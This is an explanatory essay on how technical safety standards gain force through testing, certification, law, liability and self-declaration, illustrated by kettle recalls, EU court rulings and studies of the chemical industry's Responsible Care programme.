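# Technical standards, independent certification and their power to enforce safety

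## From a written standard to a checked product: the basic terms

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements for a product, a process or an organisation. Private bodies write most standards, and following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A safety standard only describes what a safe product must be like. Laboratories test products against it, certification bodies issue certificates, accreditation bodies assess both the laboratories and the certification bodies, and public authorities can order a product off the market.

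Governments and standards bodies are now extending this arrangement to AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, takes most of its definitions from the vocabulary already used for ordinary goods. Kuch and Kirmes's *AI Certification* describes two routes for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Either the provider declares that its system meets the law, or an outside body assesses it.

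The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, define the shared vocabulary in a standard called *Conformity assessment* (2020), or ISO/IEC 17000. Its central term, conformity assessment, means the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". This covers everything from a manufacturer's own test to an outside body's certificate, and an assessment can also show that the requirements are not met.

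An electric kettle illustrates how these parts work together. The German kitchenware company Zwilling sold its 1.5-litre Enfinigy kettle in the United States from December 2019 to February 2026, for $120 to $200. The handle can loosen or break off while the kettle is full of hot water. The company received 163 reports of loose or separated handles, including one of a second-degree burn, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *ZWILLING J. A. Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles* (2026).

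### Who writes the requirements

The international safety standard for kettles is IEC 60335-2-15, *Household and similar electrical appliances*, now in its seventh edition (2024). It applies to kettles of up to 10 litres, as well as rice cookers, egg boilers and yoghurt makers, and supplements a general standard for all household appliances. An IEC technical committee, TC 61, prepared it. IEC's members are national committees, and any with an interest in the subject may take part. IEC calls its publications recommendations for international use. It does not state that any product meets them, and it accepts no liability for harm from relying on them.

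ISO covers most subjects outside electrical engineering. In Europe the corresponding bodies are CEN and, for electrical matters, CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. They often adopt international texts. For example, CENELEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2016) is IEC's 2012 kettle standard with European modifications. CENELEC's members then publish the European text as a national standard. National bodies also write their own standards, such as BS 1362 for the fuse in a British plug, and so do industry bodies and private organisations like ASTM International in the United States.

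All this takes years. CENELEC approved its version of the 2012 kettle text in October 2015. The IEC committee recommends that countries wait 12 to 36 months before adopting the 2024 edition, so that makers and laboratories can re-equip. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a European Commission plan to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four.

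Standards bodies raise part of their money by selling copies of their standards. Luxembourg's official standards shop charges 268.30, presumably euros, for one copy of the IEC kettle standard. National members also pay dues, and employers generally pay for the time their experts spend on committees. For household appliances, many of those employers are manufacturers, so the companies that must meet the requirements also help write them.

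### The maker designs to the standard

Some standards leave the maker more freedom than others. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, uses a water pipe to explain the difference between performance standards and design standards. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, and the maker may use any material that withstands it. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, so a steel pipe fails however strong it is.

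Someone has to use some judgement to decide whether a kettle complies with the standard. A kettle with an unusual construction may still comply if examination and tests show it to be substantially equivalent, and one that satisfies every clause may fail if it turns out to have another feature that makes it less safe.

A standard's coverage matters as much as its strictness. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a safety standard for a coffee pot's cord cannot give confidence in the whole pot, because it does not cover the heating element. The Enfinigy may be a milder case of the same problem. The 2024 edition of the kettle standard added requirements for handle strength, but by then the Enfinigy had been on sale for almost five years. The recommended window for national adoption opened in November 2025, three months before sales ended. It is not known whether the Enfinigy's handle would have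 failed the new tests.

### Testing, inspection and audit

Next, a laboratory receives a few samples. ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The procedure for a kettle is detailed. For example, normal operation means the kettle is filled with water to its rated capacity, with any lid closed, and the spillage test uses salt water. The laboratory measures characteristics such as surface temperature and leakage current, then writes a report that covers the standard clause by clause. The report may comment on whether the kettle meets the requirements, but it is still evidence, and the formal statement that the kettle conforms is a separate step.

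Inspection means examining an object to determine whether it meets detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", general ones. ISO gives a blood test as an example of testing and the regular check of a fire extinguisher as an example of inspection. Someone who opens a carton of kettles at a port and looks at the plugs is also inspecting. Carnahan and Phelps point out that an inspection generally shows conformity only for the items examined or the batch they came from.

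An audit gathers information about an object and evaluates it objectively against requirements set in advance. ISO/IEC allow audits of products, but the object is usually an organisation and its processes. An auditor at the kettle factory would read records of how staff check incoming handles and what they do with defective ones. Those records could be in perfect order even if the kettle were badly designed.

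Testing a small sample can miss a rare defect, as the Enfinigy shows. Zwilling sold about 157,000 of these kettles in the United States, Canada and Mexico, so the 163 reports come to roughly one for every thousand kettles. The true failure rate must be higher, since many customers never report a loose handle. But if it were one in a thousand, a laboratory that put five kettles through ordinary use would have about a one-in-two-hundred chance of seeing a failure. To compensate, laboratories strain the samples on purpose, and the kettle standard has clauses on mechanical strength and abnormal operation.

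### First, second and third parties

Almost anyone may carry out testing and inspection. How much a stranger should trust the result depends partly on who did the work, and ISO/IEC classify those who do it by their relation to the object being tested or inspected.

A first party provides the object or is itself the object. If Zwilling tests its own kettle, that is first-party assessment. It is still first-party assessment if Zwilling brings in a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, so an outsider's name on a report does not make the work independent.

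A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a department store does when it tests a kettle before stocking it. ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations and regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties, because they represent users.

A third party is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority, and ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. The definition of independence does not mention money, so a laboratory that Zwilling chooses and pays can count as a third party, provided Zwilling does not control it.

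### Declarations, certificates and accreditation

After the evidence is collected, someone reviews it, decides whether it demonstrates conformity, and issues a statement to that effect. ISO/IEC call this last step attestation. It is called a declaration (or self-declaration) when the first party issues the statement, and certification when a third party does. Second-party attestation has no name of its own, perhaps because a satisfied buyer can purchase the product without issuing a formal statement.

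So in this vocabulary, a kettle maker cannot certify its own kettle, even if it prints "certified" on the box. The organisation that wrote the standard cannot certify the kettle either. ISO states that it issues no certificates and that no company can be "certified by ISO"; separate certification bodies do that work. Certification is a legal or contractual requirement only in some industries. The certifier and the laboratory may be the same organisation. Carnahan and Phelps describe an American scheme for workplace products in which each recognised body must meet the international standard for laboratories and the one for certifiers.

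Self-declaration is the cheaper route. Carnahan and Phelps write that it generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter bad products, or where there is a way to remove them from the market. The last two conditions depend on someone else having power over the maker. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, an online guide to American practice, says that too much assessment raises prices and delays products, while too little leaves buyers without confidence in them.

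Unlike a test report, a certificate can be kept under review after it is issued. The certification body may repeat some of its checks at intervals, for instance by buying a kettle in a shop and testing it again. ISO/IEC call this surveillance. If the kettle no longer meets the requirements, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC add that the certificate conveys assurance but does not in itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. Withdrawing it cancels the body's statement that the kettle meets the requirements, but shops may keep selling the kettle unless a law or a retailer's contract requires the certificate.

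An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial and works consistently. Sources differ on whether a certifier needs accreditation. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, write that only an accredited third party may certify. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The definition of certification in ISO/IEC 17000 favours ISO's reading, since it requires a third party but does not mention accreditation.

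### Taking a kettle off sale

Zwilling announced the Enfinigy recall in its *Product Safety Recall* (2026), dated 23 March. A British government notice, *Product Recall* (2026), followed in April and stated that the kettles do not meet the country's electrical safety regulations. The American recall came in May. Zwilling acted voluntarily, but US federal law forbids anyone to sell a recalled product, whether the company agreed the recall with the CPSC or the agency ordered it.

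Other makers and importers need more pressure. In August 2026 British officials rejected a shipment of kettles, model CZ-8520, at the border. *Product Safety Report* (2026) lists inadequate earthing and a plug fuse that was too small and did not meet BS 1362. In an earlier European case, authorities had an online marketplace remove its listing for a Blupop kettle. The European Commission alert cites the EU's Low Voltage Directive and the European kettle standard. In these two cases officials judged the kettles against standards, and the law gave them the power to act.

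That power also has limits. CPSC (2026) warned Americans in August to stop using a travel kettle from the importer Balbali, after 52 reports of escaping steam or hot liquid and 20 injuries. Balbali had not agreed to an acceptable recall, so the agency only told people to throw the kettles away.

The table sets out what each actor can do on its own authority.

| Actor | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
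| Standards committee | Write and revise the requirements | Check a kettle or compel a maker to follow the text |
| Maker | Test its kettle, declare that it conforms, recall it | Certify its own kettle |
| Retailer or other buyer | Test samples and refuse to stock the kettle | Certify it or stop other shops selling it |
| Testing laboratory | Report results | Stop a sale because of a bad result |
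| Certification body | Issue, suspend or withdraw its certificate | Ban the kettle |
| Accreditation body | Attest that a laboratory or certifier is competent | Certify the kettle or remove it from sale |
| Public authority | Reject an import, order a listing or product off the market | Withdraw a private certificate, which only the issuing body can do |

Neither the British nor the American notice on the Enfinigy mentions a certificate or an outside laboratory. The recall followed reports of failing handles and came more than six years after the kettle first went on sale. A border check stopped the CZ-8520. Recall notices are a biased sample, because a kettle that fails in the laboratory and goes back to the designers never appears in one. They therefore can't show that only the authorities at the end of the chain matter. Which of these steps could a country drop before the kettle standard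 stopped mattering?

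## What it means for a standard to have authority

The steps a country could drop depend on what makes manufacturers follow the kettle standard. A law may make a standard compulsory, or it may leave the standard voluntary but give an advantage to firms that follow it. Buyers and insurers may insist on it. After an accident, a court may use it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. Several of these pressures can apply to one product at once, and they differ in who has to notice a breach before the firm faces any consequences.

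### When a law makes a standard compulsory

Legislators usually cite a standard by name, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference, and rarely copy its text into a statute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises a lawsuit over ten standards from ASTM, an American standards organisation. A private body, the International Code Council, cited all ten in its 2018 model building code, and Philadelphia and several other places adopted that code as law. Builders in those places have to follow the ASTM standards as if local legislators had written them. The law covers only the edition cited, so although ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, the revisions have no legal force until a legislature adopts them.

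The law can also dictate the test method. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and it requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted a different method, and a Rotterdam court agreed that the ISO one takes too little account of how smokers cover part of the filter. But in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the foundation on this point, holding that people who have had access to the official ISO texts cannot demand measurements by another method. A brand can therefore stay within the legal limit even if smokers inhale more than the laboratory measures.

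People who must obey a standard, or want to check whether others do, need to read it, but standards bodies charge for copies. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request to support EU laws. Standards bodies interpret the ruling narrowly, according to *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*, an article from the German workplace safety organisation KAN. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lets people read 446 harmonised standards online but charges for downloads and printed copies.

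The cigarette judgment applied the principle to ISO standards that an EU law cites. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation must be able to verify for itself whether cigarettes comply, so access must be free and the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, partly because the Court again did not address copyright. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed public repositories for standards developed under EU law. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the plan.

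American judges are moving the same way. The defendant in the ASTM case is UpCodes, a startup that posts building codes and the standards they cite, free to anyone who opens an account. In 2026 a federal appeals court refused ASTM a preliminary injunction against UpCodes because it thought the startup's fair use defence would probably succeed. The judges accepted that heavy losses might deter ASTM from updating its standards, which would harm public safety, but they had too little evidence to tell how much money ASTM was losing.

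### When a law rewards those who follow the standard

Most standards never acquire legal force. CEN and CENELEC had 24,982 European standards in early 2026, and KAN counts 3,614 of them, about one in seven, as harmonised. Even harmonised standards generally remain voluntary, and their authority comes from a rule called the presumption of conformity.

Since 1985, EU law has set only the essential requirements for a product and left the technical detail to private standards bodies, as the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. The Commission requests a standard, monitors the drafting and publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker can sell it throughout the EU, and no member state may add further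 requirements. Germany did so for construction products, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that it had broken EU law. A maker can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that its product meets the law. The EU's AI Act relies on the same presumption.

A dispute over a youth centre in Dublin tested the legal force of a harmonised standard. James Elliott Construction laid the centre's floors on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings later cracked, making the building unusable, and repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The stone contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. Ireland's High Court found in 2011 that the stone failed to meet the Irish version of the standard, particularly on sulphur content.

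Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what status the standard had. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court answered that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". A private organisation writes the text, but the Commission starts and supervises the work, and authorities use the standard's clauses to decide whether a product gets the presumption. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, takes the judgment to extend the Court's jurisdiction over standards. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the phrase concerns only that jurisdiction, meaning the Court's power to interpret a standard when a national court asks. The *Public.Resource.Org* ruling counts against this narrow reading, because the Court there relied on the same status to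 decide who may read the documents.

The judgment also held that the presumption lets a product circulate freely in the EU but does not settle whether the product was fit for a particular customer's purpose. Irish courts could apply ordinary sales law to the stone. They could also rely on tests of stone from the damaged building, even if the standard called for a different test at a different time.

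### When buyers, insurers or courts apply it

James Elliott sued for breach of contract. A contract can make a voluntary standard binding without legislation. The buyer writes the standard into the order, and a supplier that departs from it owes damages. A department store can refuse kettles that come without a test report. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover if a factory ignores the fire standard.

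These buyers and insurers still have to find the breach. The Dublin builder learned of it from cracks in the building. It filed its claim in June 2008, and the Court of Justice answered the Irish judges' questions in October 2016.

A court may also have to decide whether a firm took reasonable care, and the usual practice of the trade is evidence of what careful firms do. The classic American case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), from the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed an evening forecast of stronger winds. If they had heard it, they could have sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, where four other tows had already gone. The court held the tugs liable for failing to carry proper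 radios.

Judge Learned Hand's remarks on custom made the case famous. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a handout for an economics course, reprints extracts in which Hand writes that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He says that courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand did not need to go that far, because he found that there was no custom about radios at all, since only some tugs had them. Later courts have nonetheless treated his words as a rule. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an entry in a case-law database, lists an Ohio court that quoted them in 1999 in litigation over a train derailment.

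Hand's reasoning about tug radios also applies to written standards, although nobody had broken one in 1928. Manufacturers help write standards, so a standard may record what the trade already finds convenient. A manufacturer that follows it has good evidence of care, but a court can still decide that the whole trade was too lax.

### Plugs and insulation

Some standards need no outside enforcement. Plug dimensions, for example, are a coordination standard, which exists so that separately made things fit together. Each maker wants to match the others, and buyers can easily check the fit themselves. If a company makes plugs of an odd shape, customers discover the problem the first time they try to use one, and the company immediately loses sales. There are exceptions, such as when a dominant company profits from a connector that only its own accessories fit, but it does so openly.

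But thin insulation inside the same plug saves the maker money, and the plug works just as well on the day of purchase. The buyer may use it for years without learning that it was dangerous. Economists call this a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after they have used the product. For these qualities, the incentive is the opposite of the one for plug shapes, because the more carefully a maker's competitors follow the standard, the more it can save relative to them by quietly violating it.

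The CZ-8520 kettle, which British officials stopped at the border, illustrates both kinds of standard. A shopper could have checked in seconds whether its plug fitted a British socket, but few would have opened the plug to look at the fuse, which was too small.

### The argument in four premises

Safety standards therefore seem to need a checker in a way that coordination standards do not. The argument runs as follows.

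1. A standard has authority over a firm only if it changes what the firm does when compliance is costly.
2. A firm bears that cost only if someone is likely to discover a breach and punish it.
3. Self-declaration does not make discovery likely.
4. Independent verification, by a body that neither makes nor buys the product and has no stake in the result, does make it likely.

The conclusion is that a safety standard binds only where someone independent checks compliance and someone can act on the result.

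The conclusion does not quite follow. Premises 3 and 4 compare two ways of discovering a breach, but there are others, such as accidents, customer complaints, employees who disclose it and rivals who take the product apart. To justify the word "only", the argument needs a further premise that none of these makes discovery likely enough. Border officials do not undermine the argument, because they count as independent checkers under the definition in premise 4, even though ISO/IEC class consumer-protection regulators as second parties.

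Premise 3 is a claim about how firms behave, and evidence has to settle it. Premise 2 can be put as a rule. Let *c* be the extra cost of complying, *p* the chance that someone discovers a breach, and *L* what the firm then loses in fines, recall costs and sales. A firm that cares only about money complies when

*c* < *p* × *L*

Suppose compliance costs $2 million and a firm caught in breach loses $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so ignoring the standard saves the firm $1.5 million on average. If an outside checker raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss is $4 million and the firm does better to comply. The better choice changes at 20%, where the expected loss equals the cost of compliance.

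A government could instead leave *p* at 5% and raise the penalty, but *L* would have to exceed $40 million, and many firms do not have that much to lose. For a company worth $15 million, a 5% chance of ruin is an expected loss of at most $0.75 million, however large the fine. This limits how far harsh penalties can replace checking. Penalties are also necessary for checking to work. If nobody can fine the firm, recall the product or take away its customers, *L* is zero, and the firm loses nothing even if it is certain to be caught.

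With *L* at $10 million, the rule implies that stronger checking changes the behaviour only of firms whose cost of compliance is between $0.5 million and $4 million. Firms with lower costs comply at either level of checking, and firms with higher costs break the standard at either level. A standard that asks for cheap precautions may therefore work tolerably well with hardly any verification.

A 5% chance of discovery each year adds up to about 40% over ten years. If the $2 million pays for a single redesign and the product stays on sale for a decade, even weak checking may be enough to deter a breach, at least for a manager who thinks that far ahead. If compliance costs $2 million every year, for better steel for instance, a longer period does not help, because the savings from a breach grow along with the risk.

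### Do firms comply only out of fear?

Premise 1 is partly a decision about how to use the word "authority". A kettle designer who wants to make a safe handle may not know how much force to test it with, and the standard specifies it. The standard then changes the product without any threat. It seems fairer to call this good advice than authority, since it works only on people who already want to follow it. But such advice is a large part of what standards provide, and they would still provide it if a country abolished all its inspectors.

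Premise 2 is more open to dispute. Engineers and ships' masters have professional norms, and some of them will spend money or lose a job rather than do shoddy work. *The T.J. Hooper* contains evidence on both sides. One shipping line had equipped all its tugs with radios when no rule required it. Crew members on the two tugs that lost their barges had brought their own radios, which the court described as partly a toy and partly equipment. The owner had neither supplied nor supervised these radios, and they did not work on the voyage.

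Neither example shows that norms hold when following them costs a lot. Hand noted that a suitable set was cheap, and a line that loses fewer tows also saves money. The crews' conduct suggests that people may care about safety and still let a precaution lapse when nobody checks it. Premise 2 is too strong as a statement about every firm, but it is a reasonable guide for a regulator, who cannot tell in advance which firms have strong norms.

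Reputation is a weaker objection than it seems, because the rule already includes reputational loss in *L*. A well-known kettle company has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown importer, and that loss can far exceed any fine. But customers punish only what they find out about, so a valuable reputation raises the firm's loss from discovery without making discovery more likely.

Liability after accidents raises the chance of discovery. The Dublin building cracked, tests found the sulphur, and the Irish courts held the supplier responsible, without an independent inspection before the sale. A quarry owner who reads about the case has a reason to test the next load. Counting the court as the independent checker would preserve the conclusion but make it nearly trivial, because any country with working courts would then satisfy it.

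The counterexample holds, but it depended on a defect that nobody could miss, a builder that could trace it to one supplier, and enough money at stake for the builder to sue for years. A smoker who falls ill can seldom trace the illness to a brand whose cigarettes exceeded the tar limit. Some harms are also far larger than the assets of the firm that causes them, so no lawsuit can recover the full loss. Verification before sale matters most where one of these conditions is missing.

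### Two factories, one inspector

Two factories could make equally good kettles and follow every clause of the standard, even if an inspector visits the first every year and never the second. The standard seems to govern both, since both do what it requires. If so, checking cannot be part of what it means for a standard to have authority.

Premise 1 lets us tell them apart by asking what would happen if compliance became expensive. Suppose the price of sound handles rises, so that meeting the standard now costs each factory $2 million. The first factory, with an inspector due, keeps buying the good handles. Nobody can tell from the second factory's current kettles what it would do. It might keep buying the good handles because its engineers insist on them, or it might switch to cheaper ones because it had complied only while that cost nothing.

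The result changes if the inspector picks one of the two factories by lot, after the kettles are made, and always finds a breach if there is one. Each factory then faces a 50% chance of discovery and an expected loss of $5 million if it breaches the standard, so both comply, though the inspector visits only one. Because the prospect of a check influences them, the argument should conclude that someone independent *may* check, with a high enough probability. This is much cheaper for a country to arrange than inspecting every factory.

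The factories also illustrate three conditions that people easily confuse. A factory complies if its kettles meet the standard. It is known to comply only if other people have evidence that they do. The second factory lacks this recognition even if its kettles are perfect, so a careful retailer who cannot tell them from bad ones will pay no more for them. A factory can be punished for not complying only if someone has the power to impose a loss on it.

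Any of the three can occur without the others. If a maker holds a sound certificate for a standard that no law or customer requires, others know that it complies, but nobody would punish it for stopping. The importer of the CZ-8520 was liable to punishment whether or not anyone ever opened the plug. A supplier's own declaration does not change the product, but the supplier may be penalised if the declaration proves false. How much others can learn from it depends on how often such declarations are true.

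## Do firms follow a standard when they vouch for themselves?

A kettle maker can sell throughout the EU on a safety claim that only it has checked. If such claims were nearly always true, a country could do without certifiers for much of what it buys. But they may not be, because a firm's own declaration does not make anyone likely to discover a breach of the standard (premise 3).

### How a kettle maker declares its own product

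For ordinary household appliances, EU law asks the maker to do the following.

1. Work out which EU laws apply to the kettle, analyse its risks and choose the standards to follow.
2. Test the kettle, either in its own laboratory or in one that it pays.
3. Compile a technical file with the drawings, the risk analysis, the list of standards and the test reports.
4. Control production so that each kettle matches the one in the file.
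5. Sign an EU declaration of conformity, which names the product, the maker and the laws and standards it meets.
6. Put the CE mark on the kettle.

The CE mark on a kettle is the maker's own statement that the kettle meets EU requirements. No authority has approved the kettle, and usually none has seen the technical file. The maker must keep the file and the declaration of conformity for ten years and hand them over if an authority asks. By signing the declaration, the maker takes legal responsibility for the kettle's conformity, even if an outside laboratory ran every test. For some more hazardous products, such as lifts, EU law also requires assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do this.

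Carnahan and Phelps reserve self-declaration mainly for products that can do little harm, or for cases where someone can penalise the maker or remove the product. It works better if users can see defects and complain about them. The authorities must also be able to trace the maker, and they must take products off the shelves and test them. Visible defects and active authorities make discovery more likely, and a maker who can be traced can be penalised. A kettle meets these conditions only partly. Users can see a leaking lid but not an undersized fuse, and a small importer may have closed down by the time an official finds the fault.

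A firm can also make a false declaration by mistake. Engineers who overlook a weak handle when they design a kettle may well overlook it again when they choose the tests. Penalties do little to prevent this kind of error, because the firm does not know it is in breach.

It is hard to say how often declarations are true, because finding out would require independent tests of a random sample of products, and authorities mostly test the ones they already suspect. There is better evidence from the US chemical industry, where many companies made the same promise and the government was already collecting data on how their plants performed.

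### A promise from the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. From 1980 to 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the industry association. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association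 could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no limit on emissions. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste, but each company decided how large they would be and where to make them. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it with a plan to use less office paper. A member's emissions could therefore rise without the member breaking the code or signing a false report. Emissions data are a better test of whether the programme achieved its purpose than of whether its members were honest.

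Since 1987, US plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 chemical plants up to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

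The programme may not have caused the slower improvement, since the companies that joined were different to begin with. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members' pace did not change. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

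Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, took another approach to the problem of who joins, looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs the company less, so its Louisiana plant may become a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana can therefore show the effect of membership itself.

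The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Plants in the sample cut pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase offsets nearly four years of average reductions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, though some companies surely do transfer technology this way. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that members reduced their pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

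King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could make a plant dirtier because membership works like insurance. If all members look equally responsible from outside, campaigners and regulators can't easily pick out the worst, and a company under less pressure spends less on scrubbers. Consistent with this, Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulation. The programme seems to have reassured outsiders, and their confidence may have been justified, at least about accidents.

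### Accidents went the other way

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which employers must report to the US workplace safety agency. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

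In the raw data, however, members' plants had accidents more often than other plants, in 1.59% of plant-years (one plant observed for one year) compared with 1.12%. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of company that joins. Under the corrected model, members' plants would have had accidents in 4.31% of plant-years without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. That is a large correction to base on 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. When the economists instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but its effect could be several times smaller than the headline estimate.

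The same self-assessed programme reduced accidents but not pollution, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think this is because only safety paid for itself. A plant with fewer accidents saves on liability and insurance. Much of the improvement in safety comes from management attention, which costs little, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. A chief executive who must sign an annual safety report and face other chief executives at regional meetings is likely to give safety more attention. Reducing emissions, however, often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals that plants had to report.

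Under the rule that a firm complies when *c* < *p* × *L*, safety had a low cost of compliance (*c*) and a high chance of discovery (*p*), because a company can hardly hide a death. For emissions, the main obstacle was a small *L*, since a plant that legally released more of an unregulated chemical had little to lose. Discovery was less of an obstacle because the government published emissions for each plant.

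This evidence supports premise 3 only in part. Self-assessment had no visible benefit where nothing else penalised a poor result, but it seems to have helped reduce accidents, which courts and insurers already penalised. But companies outside the programme faced the same courts and insurers, so if the estimate is right, self-assessment and peer pressure reduced accidents more than outside pressure alone had.

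### Then the certifiers came

Critics did not trust the self-assessments. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes an experiment by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

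The industry's spokesman responded to the academic findings in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the programme now had a modernised management system and a compulsory security scheme with third-party verification. In June 2002 the association voted to require certification by outside bodies from 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and must renew every three years.

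The change also allows a test of premise 4. If independent verification makes firms comply, members should have improved relative to non-members after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on average on the emissions of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

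These results suggest that an outside checker is not enough. One likely explanation is that the certifiers assessed management systems, so a company could pass by having a procedure for setting and reviewing pollution targets, even if its emissions stayed the same. Stricter checking may not produce a result that the standard does not require.

The accident finding may have other explanations. Li and colleagues suggest in their 2014 draft that safe plants were already in the companies' own interest, so certifiers could add little. They also found that between 1995 and 2010 membership no longer reduced accidents significantly, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. Serious accidents are also rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

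King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators assess one another. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown, so a bad assessment could cost an operator its income. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes combine an impartial evaluation of compliance with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

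### Defence contractors and their networks

The Responsible Care codes were loose enough that a company could follow them and achieve little. The US Defense Department's cybersecurity rules are much more specific. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One requirement is a second proof of identity, besides a password, for certain logins.

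For years, contractors mostly vouched for themselves. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the controls their contracts required. Auditors found gaps in basic precautions, including weak passwords and networks without multi-factor authentication. The audit covered a small selection of companies, so its findings can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

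Such a breach is harder to notice than a broken kettle handle. A spy who copies a design file leaves the original in place, and the contractor may still deliver good parts on time for years. The contractor keeps the savings from lax security, while the armed forces suffer most of the harm. This case fits premise 3 better than the others here.

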